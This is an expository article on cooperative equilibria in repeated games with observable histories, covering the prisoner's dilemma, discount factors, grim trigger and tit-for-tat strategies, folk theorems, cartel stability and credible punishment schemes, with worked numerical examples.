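# Efficient cooperative equilibria in repeated games with observable histories

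## Stage games, repeated games and histories

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a repeated game, the same people face such a choice over and over. The players might be two firms that set prices every month, farmers who share a pasture, or neighbouring states that could each gain at the other's expense. Repetition matters because people can respond tomorrow to what others do today. Partners who would cheat each other in a single meeting may deal honestly for years, with no court to enforce it, because each expects to lose more from the other's response than they would gain by cheating.

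An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by departing from alone. It is efficient if no other outcome would help one person without hurting another, and histories are observable if everyone can see what everyone did before. "Cooperative" has its everyday sense here, and players in a repeated game are not bound by any agreement. Cooperative game theory is a different branch that starts from binding agreements, as the Nobel Prize committee's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains.

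### A single meeting

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor offers the same deal to two prisoners in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if both had stayed silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its bearing on nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the prisoners and the name to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

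The running example is a version with the payoffs below, which also appears in Slantchev's *Game Theory* (2004). Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives player 1 exactly 1 more in both cases, so player 1 does not need to guess what player 2 will do. Player 2 has the same payoffs. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

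The payoffs have to represent everything the players care about. If they were only sums of money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other's income, as the Nobel Prize committee points out, and there might be no dilemma to study.

The *stage game* is the game played in each round. It consists of the players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here there are two players with two actions each, and the table gives their payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Defecting raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this stage game.

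An outcome is *efficient* if no other feasible outcome makes some player better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players do better under mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is efficient with these payoffs, since two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average about 1.5 a round, which is less than 2. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 3, taking turns would give each player about 2.5 a round, and mutual cooperation would not be efficient. An efficient outcome can also be unfair. The outcome in which one player gets 3 and the other 0 is efficient, since any change would leave the first player worse off.

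The last notion from the single meeting is the *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. To find it, take each action the opponent might choose, work out the player's best reply to it, and pick the opponent's action that leaves the player with least:

v = min (over the opponent's actions) of max (over the player's own actions) of the player's payoff.

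The best reply earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the minmax payoff in the running example is 1. The punisher cannot lower it by randomising, because any chance of cooperation raises what the other player can earn. In every equilibrium, whether the game is played once or repeated, each player earns at least the minmax payoff. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives a short proof by contradiction. A player whose equilibrium payoff was below the minmax could do better by switching to the best reply in every round, but no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium.

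In the running example the floor equals the Nash payoff of 1, but in other games it can be lower. Modica starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Modica then adds a third action, P, that hurts both the player who uses it and the opponent. The only Nash equilibrium still pays 1, but an opponent who plays P can hold a player down to −1.

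### Many meetings

In the repeated game, the same two players meet in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and choose simultaneously in each. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the baseline model, in which the players and the stage game stay fixed and the rounds have no intrinsic link, so defecting today does not change tomorrow's payoff table. Players can link the rounds only by letting their current actions depend on what happened before.

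The *history* is the record of all actions taken in earlier rounds. It is empty at round 0. There are four possible histories at round 1, one for each cell of the table, sixteen at round 2, and 1,048,576 at round 10. Under *perfect monitoring*, the technical name for observable histories, every player sees all past actions, so both enter each round with the same record. They see only actions, so if a player tosses a coin to decide whether to defect, the opponent can react to the resulting choice but not to the odds, as Slantchev notes.

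A *strategy* in the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. "Always defect" is a strategy that ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 0 and then copies the other player's action from the previous round. Under a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until someone deviates and then switches to a punishment. Because the rule must cover every history, including those the player never expects to reach, even short games have many strategies. With two players and two actions each, a three-round game has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so each player has 2^21, or more than two million, strategies, not counting those that randomize.

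### Putting a value on the future

To compare strategies, a player needs one number for a whole stream of payoffs. The usual method uses a *discount factor* δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With u(t) as the payoff in round t, the discounted sum is

u(0) + δ u(1) + δ² u(2) + … = Σ δ^t u(t).

Perpetual mutual cooperation gives z = 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …. Multiplying by δ shifts the series along by one place, so z − δz = 2 and z = 2/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 20, a figure that is hard to compare with anything in the table. Game theorists therefore multiply the sum by (1 − δ) and work with the *average payoff*,

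(1 − δ) Σ δ^t u(t).

The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − δ), so multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by (1 − δ) gives a weighted average. Perpetual cooperation then has an average payoff of 2 and perpetual defection an average of 1, the same as their per-round payoffs in the table. Early rounds have more weight, so if the players take turns exploiting each other, the one who goes first averages 3/(1 + δ) and the other 3δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 these averages are about 1.58 and 1.42, and the difference shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

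The average payoff equals (1 − δ) times this round's payoff plus δ times the *continuation payoff*, the average payoff a player expects from the next round onwards. At δ = 0.9, this round has a weight of one tenth and all later rounds together have a weight of nine tenths. Two players who cooperate in this round and defect in every later round get 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 each. Nearly every argument about repeated games compares a change in the first term with a change in the second.

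Ali's (2011) *Notes for Economics 200c* gives two interpretations of δ. One is impatience. A firm that can earn 5 per cent interest between rounds values a payment of 1.05 next round the same as a payment of 1 now, so its δ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

δ can also be read as the probability that the relationship continues after each round, with no impatience involved. Counting from round 0, round t then takes place with probability δ^t, so a player who adds up payoffs without discounting expects Σ δ^t u(t), the same formula as before. With δ = 0.9 the relationship lasts ten rounds on average, and multiplying by (1 − δ) means dividing by that expected length. If players are impatient and the relationship may also end, the two factors multiply, so a discount factor of 0.95 and a 0.9 chance of another round give δ = 0.855.

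The second reading also explains how an infinite horizon can apply to mortal players. The relationship is certain to end eventually, but the players never know in advance that a round will be the last. If they did, they would have no future play to consider in that round. Neither reading gives an exact figure for δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) argues for equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount rate, because players are often unsure how long they will keep dealing with each other, sometimes in ways too vague to model, and future interest rates are also uncertain.

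### Equilibrium after every history

A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is a pair of strategies such that neither player can raise their payoff by switching to another. It requires strategies to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes, so it can rely on threats off that path that a player would not want to carry out.

In Modica's game with the harmful action P, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a rational player would not carry out. Suppose two players meet exactly twice, without discounting, and each plans to cooperate first and then, in the second round, to defect if the other cooperated and to play P if not. Keeping to the plan earns 3 + 1 = 4. Defecting at the start earns 4 and then at most −1, for a total of at most 3, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But if one player does defect in the first round, the other is supposed to play P, which gives a lower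 payoff than defecting, whatever the opponent does, and there is no later round in which to recover the loss.

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed those strategies. The concept is convenient in an infinitely repeated game because, after any history, the players face the same stage game repeated forever, just as they did at the start.

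The *one-shot deviation principle* makes it unnecessary to check every alternative strategy after every history, which would be impractical because there are so many of each. In a one-shot deviation, a player departs from their strategy in a single round, after a particular history, and follows it afterwards. According to the principle, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain from a one-shot deviation after any history.

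One direction is obvious, since a profitable one-shot deviation is a profitable deviation. For the other, Ali gives a proof in two steps.

1. Suppose some long and complicated deviation raises a player's average payoff. Discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless, so most of the gain must come early. In the running example the payoffs in any round differ by at most 3, so what happens from round T onwards can change the average by at most 3δ^T. If δ = 0.9 and the deviation gains 0.1, everything from round 39 onwards accounts for less than 0.05 of it. The player could return to the original strategy at that point and still come out ahead, so there is a profitable deviation that lasts a finite number of rounds.
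2. Now look at the last round in which this shortened plan departs from the original strategy. Afterwards the player follows the original, so this last departure is itself a one-shot deviation. If it pays, the search is over. If it does not, the player can drop it at no loss, and the round before becomes the last departure. Working backwards in this way must turn up a profitable single step somewhere, because a plan made up entirely of unprofitable steps could not have been profitable as a whole.

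The first step requires discounting. Suppose instead that the players cared only about their long-run average payoff over infinitely many rounds, and that both always cooperated. A single defection would add 1 to the defector's payoff in one round and leave the average unchanged, so no one-shot deviation would benefit a player. Defecting forever would still raise the defector's average from 2 to 3.

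With discounting, the principle settles two simple cases in the running example. If both players always defect, a player who cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and changes nothing later, because the opponent ignores the history. "Always defect" on both sides is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ. If both players always cooperate, a single defection earns 3 instead of 2 and also changes nothing later, so unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium. More generally, repeating a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after every history is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. Repetition therefore never rules out mutual defection. It can sustain cooperation only if players make their cooperation depend on the history.

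### How the theory began

In the 1950s several game theorists suspected that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if the game went on long enough. Luce and Raiffa discussed this in their 1957 textbook. The idea circulated as folklore, so the later theorems about the payoffs that patient players can sustain are called folk theorems.

In work on bargaining in 1956, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that many agreements hold only because the parties see that by cheating they would lose future agreements worth more than the momentary gain. He also suggested that people who will deal with each other only once can create future dealings artificially by splitting one large issue into a series of small ones. He offered no proof, and the Nobel Prize committee judged that game theory at the time lacked the means for one.

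Robert Aumann gave the first general theorem in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959). As he summarised it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), the theorem concerns a "supergame", an infinite sequence of plays of one game in which players care about their long-run average payoff. To capture the steady state of a long relationship, Aumann required that no group of players, of any size, can change its strategies together so that every member gains. The payoffs that meet this condition are exactly those of the "acceptable" outcomes of the original game, in which outsiders can always stop a group from making all its members better off. Restricted to groups of one, the result becomes a folk theorem for Nash equilibrium.

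Aumann assumed that players were infinitely patient, and for years most work on the subject did the same. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) named James Friedman as an early exception. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) showed that players who discount the future only slightly can sustain outcomes that give each of them a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Mutual cooperation in the running example is such an outcome, since it gives each player a payoff of 2, compared with 1 in the stage-game equilibrium.

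## When losing future cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting

The simplest strategy that makes cooperation depend on the history is the *grim trigger*. A player who uses it cooperates from round 0 until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

Suppose both players in the running example use grim trigger. If neither defects, each averages 2. A player who defects gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, because the other player then defects forever. At δ = 0.9, the defector's discounted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. At δ = 0.4, it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so defecting is better.

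The general condition has the same form. Let c be the payoff per round from cooperation, d the best payoff a player can get by deviating for one round, and p the payoff per round after a deviation. Permanent punishment deters deviation if

c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp.

Solving for δ gives the *critical discount factor*:

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

In the running example, the threshold for δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At that value, the present round has the same weight as all later rounds combined, so a defector's gain of 1 now balances the loss of 1 in every later round. If δ is the probability that the relationship continues after each round, δ = 1/2 means it lasts two rounds on average.

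Waiting for a better moment to defect does not help. Slantchev calculates that defecting in round t changes a player's average payoff by δ^t(1 − 2δ), so delay shrinks the gain or loss but does not change its sign.

The formula does not include the payoff of 0 that a lone cooperator gets, because in equilibrium each player expects the other to cooperate until someone defects. A player unsure of the other's strategy would also have to weigh the risk of being exploited.

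No strategies can sustain cooperation in this game when δ is below 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold to show how abrupt the change is. Below 1/2 the only equilibrium is defection in every round, and at 1/2 many others appear. The following argument covers players who do not randomise. A defector can always secure at least 1 in each later round, so cooperating now is worthwhile only for a player whose continuation payoff is at least 1/δ, which is more than 2 when δ is below 1/2. The two players cannot both expect more than 2, since no outcome gives them more than 4 in total, so they never cooperate in the same round. Without joint cooperation, a round gives them at most 3 in total. A lone cooperator would need a continuation payoff above 2, and the other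 player can always get at least 1, which adds up to more than 3, so neither player ever cooperates.

### Reverting to a stage-game equilibrium

The grim trigger works here because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Friedman's theorem extends this idea to other games. If the stage game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player i a payoff of e(i), and a feasible outcome that gives every player i a payoff v(i) greater than e(i), then for high enough δ the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is v(i).

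To prove it, let the players choose the actions that yield the payoffs v(i) in every round until someone deviates, and play the Nash equilibrium in every round after that. Let d(i) be the highest payoff player i can get in one round by deviating while the others keep to their actions. By the one-shot deviation principle, we only need to check one-round deviations after two kinds of history.

1. Nobody has deviated yet. Player i stays in line if v(i) ≥ (1 − δ)d(i) + δe(i). As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches e(i), which is smaller than v(i). The inequality therefore holds for every δ above some value less than 1. Each player has such a value, and the largest of them is the critical discount factor for the group.
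2. Someone has deviated. The players now repeat a Nash equilibrium of the stage game whatever happens, which is always subgame-perfect.

LSE's *Repeated Games* strengthens the threat when the stage game has several Nash equilibria by having the players revert to the one that is worst for whoever deviated. It allows any of these equilibria to follow if several players deviate at once, because a Nash equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

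Some payoffs require a mixture of outcomes. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, handles these with a public lottery, whose result every player sees before choosing. Suppose that in each round of the running example the lottery selects cooperation by both players with probability 3/4, and defection by player 1 with cooperation by player 2 with probability 1/4. Player 1 then averages 2.25 and player 2 averages 1.5. Both do better than 1, so the theorem applies, but the unequal split needs more patience. Defecting always gains a player 1 in the current round, so a player whose average payoff is v will cooperate when the lottery requires it only if δ(v − 1) ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/v. This threshold is 2/3 for player 2 and about 0.44 for player 1. Both players will therefore follow the lottery only if δ is at least 2/3, because player 2 has the lower average payoff and so less to lose by defecting.

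Equilibrium payoffs in this game must be feasible, and no outcome gives both players more than 2. Slantchev therefore goes too far in writing that any pair of payoffs above 1 and up to 3 can be an equilibrium outcome.

Reversion is a credible threat because, unlike the harmful action P in Modica's game, it doesn't require any player to act against their own interest. Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out in a footnote, but the strategies are also subgame perfect.

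For grim trigger to be subgame-perfect, however, players must also respond to their own defections. Slantchev describes a "naive" grim trigger, under which each player reacts only to the other's defections. Suppose player 2 defects in round 0. Player 1 will defect from round 1 onwards, but under the naive rule player 2 must cooperate in round 1, because player 1 has not defected yet. Player 2 would get 0 in that round and 1 in each later round, an average of δ, but could get 1 in every round by defecting. The naive version is therefore not subgame-perfect at any δ. Under the proper grim trigger, both players would defect from round 1 onwards.

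### How long the punishment has to last

Patient players do not need a permanent punishment. At δ = 0.9 the grim trigger costs a defector nine times as much as the defection gains. Suppose instead that a defection leads to T rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again regardless of what happened in between. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next T rounds, so the threat works if

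δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1.

No player has a reason to cooperate during the punishment, because doing so gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1 and does not shorten the punishment.

The table gives the critical discount factor for several lengths T. For δ = 0.9, the last column gives each player's expected payoff from the round after a defection onwards, 1 + δ^T.

| Rounds of punishment | Critical discount factor | Continuation payoff after a defection (δ = 0.9) |
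|---|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.66 |
| Forever | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds. Adding a third round lowers the threshold by about 0.07, while all the rounds after the fourth together lower it by only 0.02 more.

When both players use *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, a lone defection is punished for a single round. Each player cooperates if both chose the same action in the previous round and defects if they chose different ones. After a lone defection the actions differ, so both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate again because their actions matched. In the running example, the defector gets 3 and then 1 over these two rounds, instead of 2 and 2 from cooperating. The totals are equal, but the defector gets the larger payoff first, so defecting is better by (1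 − δ)², which is positive at every δ below 1. At δ = 0.9 the gain is only 0.01, but the strategy pair is still not an equilibrium.

One round of punishment deters defection if δ(c − p) ≥ d − c, where δ is the discount factor and c, p and d are the payoffs from mutual cooperation, mutual defection and defecting against a cooperator. If the payoff from mutual defection were 0.5 instead of 1, win-stay, lose-shift would deter defection when δ is at least 2/3.

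Win-stay, lose-shift gets its reputation from evolutionary tournaments. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, it can outperform tit-for-tat in them by exploiting unconditional cooperators while resisting invasion by defectors. It exploits unconditional cooperators because a player who defects against one by accident gets 3, and the rule is then to keep defecting. Its resistance to defectors is less secure in the running example. A permanent defector who meets a win-stay, lose-shift player alternates between 3 and 1, which averages (3 + δ)/(1 + δ), slightly more than the 2 that two win-stay, lose-shift players earn with each other.

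A harsh punishment doesn't lower payoffs if everyone follows the strategies perfectly, because nobody ever has to carry it out, but it does lower them when players make mistakes. Suppose δ = 0.99 and an accidental defection triggers the punishment in one round in a hundred. Ignoring the payoffs in the round of the accident itself, players who use the grim trigger average about 1.5, because an accident eventually ends their cooperation for good. Players who punish for two rounds average about 1.98. Patient players who make mistakes therefore do better with shorter punishments, unless they are so close to the threshold that only long ones would deter defection.

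*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* studies a related setting, where players take turns to move, make no errors and respond only to the last round. It derives which of these strategies cooperate fully with themselves and are also Nash equilibria. The conditions limit how often a player can forgive, that is, cooperate right after being exploited, and they allow more forgiveness as the benefit to the other player grows relative to the cost of cooperating. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the probability of cooperating after being exploited plus the probability of cooperating after mutual defection cannot exceed 1. A player who always cooperates after mutual defection must therefore always defect after being exploited. A player who never cooperates after mutual defection, but always cooperates after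 exploiting the other, can forgive half of all exploitations.

### Temptation, loss and patience

If G = d − c is the gain from a defection and L = c − p is the loss in each later round, the critical discount factor is G/(G + L), which depends only on the ratio of G to L. In the running example, raising the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 4 doubles G and raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. Lowering the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 0.5 instead increases L and lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 0.4.

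A change in circumstances often affects both the gain from defecting and the loss of future cooperation. Escrihuela-Villar (2026), in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, studies two firms that sell similar products and keep prices high with a grim trigger. When buyers switch more readily between the products, competitive profits fall relative to collusive ones, so the punishment is more severe. But a firm that cheats also wins more customers, and this effect is larger. In one set of numerical solutions, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.68 when the elasticity of substitution is 2 to 0.85 when it is 4. Earlier models by Collie and Gallice, in which the firms sell identical products, gave the opposite result. The direction of the effect evidently depends on how much a cheating firm can take from its rival, not on the trigger strategy, which all of these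 models could share.

Patience may also differ between players. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives the same threshold for two sellers, each with its own discount factor, and collusion holds only if both reach it. In the running example, a player with δ = 0.9 and one with δ = 0.4 cannot sustain mutual cooperation with the grim trigger, because the less patient player would defect at once.

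The time between meetings also matters. If players value a payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff now, those who meet once a year have a discount factor of 0.95 per round, far above the threshold of 1/2. If they met only once every fourteen years, it would be 0.95^14, or about 0.49, and cooperation would fail.

### More players

Adding players usually makes cooperation harder. The standard illustration is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Cooperation here means forming a cartel, which raises prices for consumers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* works out when n firms can share the monopoly output equally by threatening to return to the stage-game equilibrium forever.

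Let the price be 1 minus total output, and let production cost nothing. A monopoly would produce 1/2 and earn 1/4, so each cartel member produces 1/(2n) and earns 1/(4n). In the stage-game equilibrium each firm produces 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)². A firm that cheats while the others keep to their quotas faces a remaining demand of (n + 1)/(2n). Its best output is half of that, and its profit is the square of that output, (n + 1)²/(16n²). Putting the three profits into the formula and simplifying gives

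critical δ = (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Firms | Cartel profit per firm | Profit from cheating | Stage-game equilibrium profit | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.064 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

As n grows, the threshold approaches 1. Each member's share of the cartel profit, which is the most it can lose per round, shrinks towards zero. The profit from cheating falls only to 1/16, because one firm can still expand while the others restrict their output. With a hundred firms, cheating for one round earns as much as cooperating for 25.

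For a given δ, the full cartel therefore breaks down beyond some number of firms, but the remaining threat can still support partial collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation at a given δ is all or nothing because players have only two actions. Firms can instead choose the lowest output that the threat can support. Two firms with δ = 0.4 fall short of the 0.53 they need to sustain the monopoly output of 0.25 each. They can still sustain about 0.271 each, compared with 0.333 in the stage-game equilibrium, and each earns 0.124 instead of 0.125. Each critical discount factor applies to a particular outcome, and a less collusive outcome may require much less patience.

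### Ending a benefit

"Punishment" is a strong word for what happens in these equilibria. In the running example, a defector ends up with 1 per round, which is what each player would get if they had never cooperated. The other player withdraws only the extra 1 that cooperation had been adding. Friedman argued that the usual notions of "threat" make no sense in non-cooperative supergames, and offered "temptation" as the nearest equivalent. That fits the theorem well, since each player compares a short-lived gain from defecting with the value of the cooperation it would end, and neither needs to threaten the other with harm.

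The value of the relationship therefore limits how much reversion can deter. Reversion cannot support an outcome that leaves a player worse off than the stage-game equilibrium, however patient the players are. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of a Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm leads and the other adjusts to it. In the market above, the leader would produce 1/2 and earn 1/8, and the follower would produce 1/4 and earn 1/16. The follower would earn 1/9 in the stage-game equilibrium, so reversion would reward it for deviating. To keep the follower in its role, the leader would need a punishment that pushes the follower's profits below the stage-game level, and such punishments can reduce the leader's profits too.

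## Threats that players would carry out

If a punishment also hurts the player who imposes it, that player may not go through with it. A potential defector who expects the others to back down has no reason to fear the threat. Nash equilibrium allows such threats, but subgame perfection excludes them by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history.

In the running example, players would carry out the grim trigger's threat because defecting is the best reply to a player who will always defect. Tit-for-tat and a threat of permanent punishment described by Robert Aumann can also deter defection in a Nash equilibrium, but players would often do better not to carry out the punishment.

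### Tit-for-tat

If both players in the running example use tit-for-tat, they cooperate in every round, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so checking subgame perfection only requires considering what happened in that round. The table shows player 1's payoffs for following tit-for-tat and for departing from it once, while player 2 follows it throughout.

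| Last round | Player 1 follows tit-for-tat | Player 1 departs once | Following is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2, 2, 2, … (average 2) | 3, 0, 3, 0, … (average 3/(1 + δ)) | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Only player 2 defected | 3, 0, 3, 0, … (average 3/(1 + δ)) | 2, 2, 2, … (average 2) | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| Only player 1 defected | 0, 3, 0, 3, … (average 3δ/(1 + δ)) | 1, 1, 1, … (average 1) | δ ≥ 1/2 |
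| Both defected | 1, 1, 1, … (average 1) | 0, 3, 0, 3, … (average 3δ/(1 + δ)) | δ ≤ 1/2 |

All four conditions hold only at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, a player whose opponent has just defected averages about 1.58 by retaliating, because the two players then take turns exploiting each other. Cooperating instead restores mutual cooperation and earns an average of 2.

The same threshold appears in every row because, after any history, cooperating against tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 2 in the next. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile after every history if 2δ is greater than 1, and after none if 2δ is less than 1. A patient player does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating in every round, even straight after a defection, and so would not carry out the retaliation that tit-for-tat requires.

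MIT's *Problem Set 4* (2013) asks students to prove the general version. If mutual cooperation gives each player x and a lone defector gets y, with the other two payoffs as in the running example, tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect if and only if y − x = 1 and δ = 1/x. If the lone defector's payoff rose from 3 to 3.1, tit-for-tat would therefore not be subgame-perfect at any discount factor.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma and Associated Games*, showed that the difficulty goes well beyond tit-for-tat. They studied *reactive* strategies, in which a player responds only to the opponent's past actions, possibly all of them, and ignores their own. Suppose one player uses a reactive strategy, the other uses any strategy, and neither randomises. If the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect when the other player's discount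 factor varies within some interval, however small, then both players defect in every round.

The proof compares two histories that differ only in what the reactive player did. The reactive player ignores their own past actions, so their strategy from then on is the same after both. By subgame perfection, the opponent plays a best response to that strategy in both cases, so the opponent's payoff from then on must be the same. With tit-for-tat, player 1 must therefore do equally well whether player 2 cooperated or defected in the last round, provided player 1 cooperated. This requires 2 = 3/(1 + δ), which holds only at δ = 1/2.

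For the equality to hold at every δ in an interval, the opponent's payoff in each later round must be the same after both histories. The four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are all different, so the players' actions in each of those rounds must be the same too. The reactive player's past actions therefore don't affect later play, so that player never has a reason to cooperate. The opponent then has no reason to cooperate either.

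Randomising does not remove this sensitivity to δ. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, found all the symmetric Nash equilibria in which players respond only to the opponent's last move and do not discount the future. This covers games where a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the opponent's. The running example is such a game, and their equilibrium conditions allow a player to always cooperate after cooperation and forgive a defection with any probability up to 1/2.

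Discounting and subgame perfection together leave much less freedom in choosing how often to forgive a defection. Forgiving with probability q reduces the next-round reward for cooperating from 2 to 2(1 − q). A player will randomise only if both actions are equally good, which requires 2δ(1 − q) = 1. At δ = 0.9, q must be exactly 4/9. If δ rises slightly while q stays at 4/9, a player who is supposed to retaliate some of the time would rather always forgive.

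### Accepting a punishment

Players who also respond to their own past actions can avoid the problem. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes Robert Sugden's variant of tit-for-tat, in which each player is in either good or bad standing. Both start in good standing. The rule is to cooperate if the opponent is in good standing or if one's own standing is bad, and otherwise to defect. A player who defects when the rule requires cooperation loses good standing, and regains it by cooperating for one round.

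If player 1 defects in the running example, player 1 cooperates in the next round while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again. Player 2 does not lose good standing by retaliating, so the retaliation ends there. Each player's incentives can be checked in turn:

- Defecting gains player 1 a payoff of 1 now and costs 2 in the next round, which is not worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2.
- Refusing to cooperate during the punishment also gains 1 now and costs 2 in the next round, because the punishment is merely postponed.
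- The punisher gets 3, the highest payoff in the game.

The strategy is therefore subgame-perfect at every δ from 1/2 upwards.

The victim recovers only 1 of the 2 lost. Sugden considered versions with more rounds of reparation, but an offender might then prefer to give up on cooperation. In the running example, a player who accepts r rounds of exploitation before cooperation resumes averages 2δ^r, while a player who defects forever gets 1. Two rounds of reparation require δ to be at least 0.71, and three rounds require 0.79. Under this strategy, players must be more patient when the punishment is longer, because the offender has to go along with it.

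### Rowena and Colin

In Sugden's rule the punisher benefits from punishing. *War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), uses a game in which one player can punish the other's greed only by also hurting himself. Rowena decides whether to divide some money evenly or greedily. At the same time, Colin decides whether to acquiesce or to punish, and punishing leaves both with nothing. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

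| | Colin acquiesces | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena divides evenly** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena divides greedily** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a single meeting, Rowena never earns less by being greedy than by splitting evenly, and Colin always earns more by acquiescing than by punishing. The only Nash equilibrium is for Rowena to be greedy and Colin to acquiesce. Reverting to that equilibrium cannot deter Rowena, because she earns 100 in it.

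Colin can instead threaten to punish Rowena forever if she is ever greedy, a threat Aumann compared to "mutually assured destruction". She would then get 100 once and 0 afterwards, an average of 100(1 − δ), compared with 10 from dividing evenly. The threat deters her if 10 ≥ 100(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.9. No threat can deter her at a lower δ, because Colin cannot push her payoff below 0.

The strategies are a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one. Once Rowena has been greedy, punishing her forever gives Colin an average of 0, while acquiescing would give him at least 1 in every round, even if she remained greedy. If Rowena foresees this, she has no reason to take the threat seriously.

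### Punishing those who fail to punish

Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, solved this problem in the 1970s for players who do not discount the future. Their solution limits the length of the punishment and gives the punisher a reason to carry it out. Without discounting, we can simply add up gains and losses in Aumann's game.

1. Rowena divides evenly and Colin acquiesces for as long as neither deviates.
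2. If Rowena is greedy, she gains 90. Colin punishes her for ten rounds, which costs her 100 compared with dividing evenly. Then both return to step 1.
3. Punishing also costs Colin 100. Suppose he acquiesces to another greedy division instead. He then gets 1 in that round, and Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily for eleven more rounds. He loses 9 in each of these twelve rounds, a total of 108, so he does better to punish her.

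Rowena needs no further incentive to punish Colin, because she gets 100 each time she does so. In other games, punishing a player who failed to punish may also hurt the punisher. A third punishment must then support the second, a fourth must support the third, and so on. Aumann illustrated this with a driver whom a policeman has stopped for speeding. The driver doesn't offer a bribe for fear that the policeman would report it, and the policeman would refuse a bribe for fear that the driver would report him. The driver would report him because the driver could be reported for not doing so.

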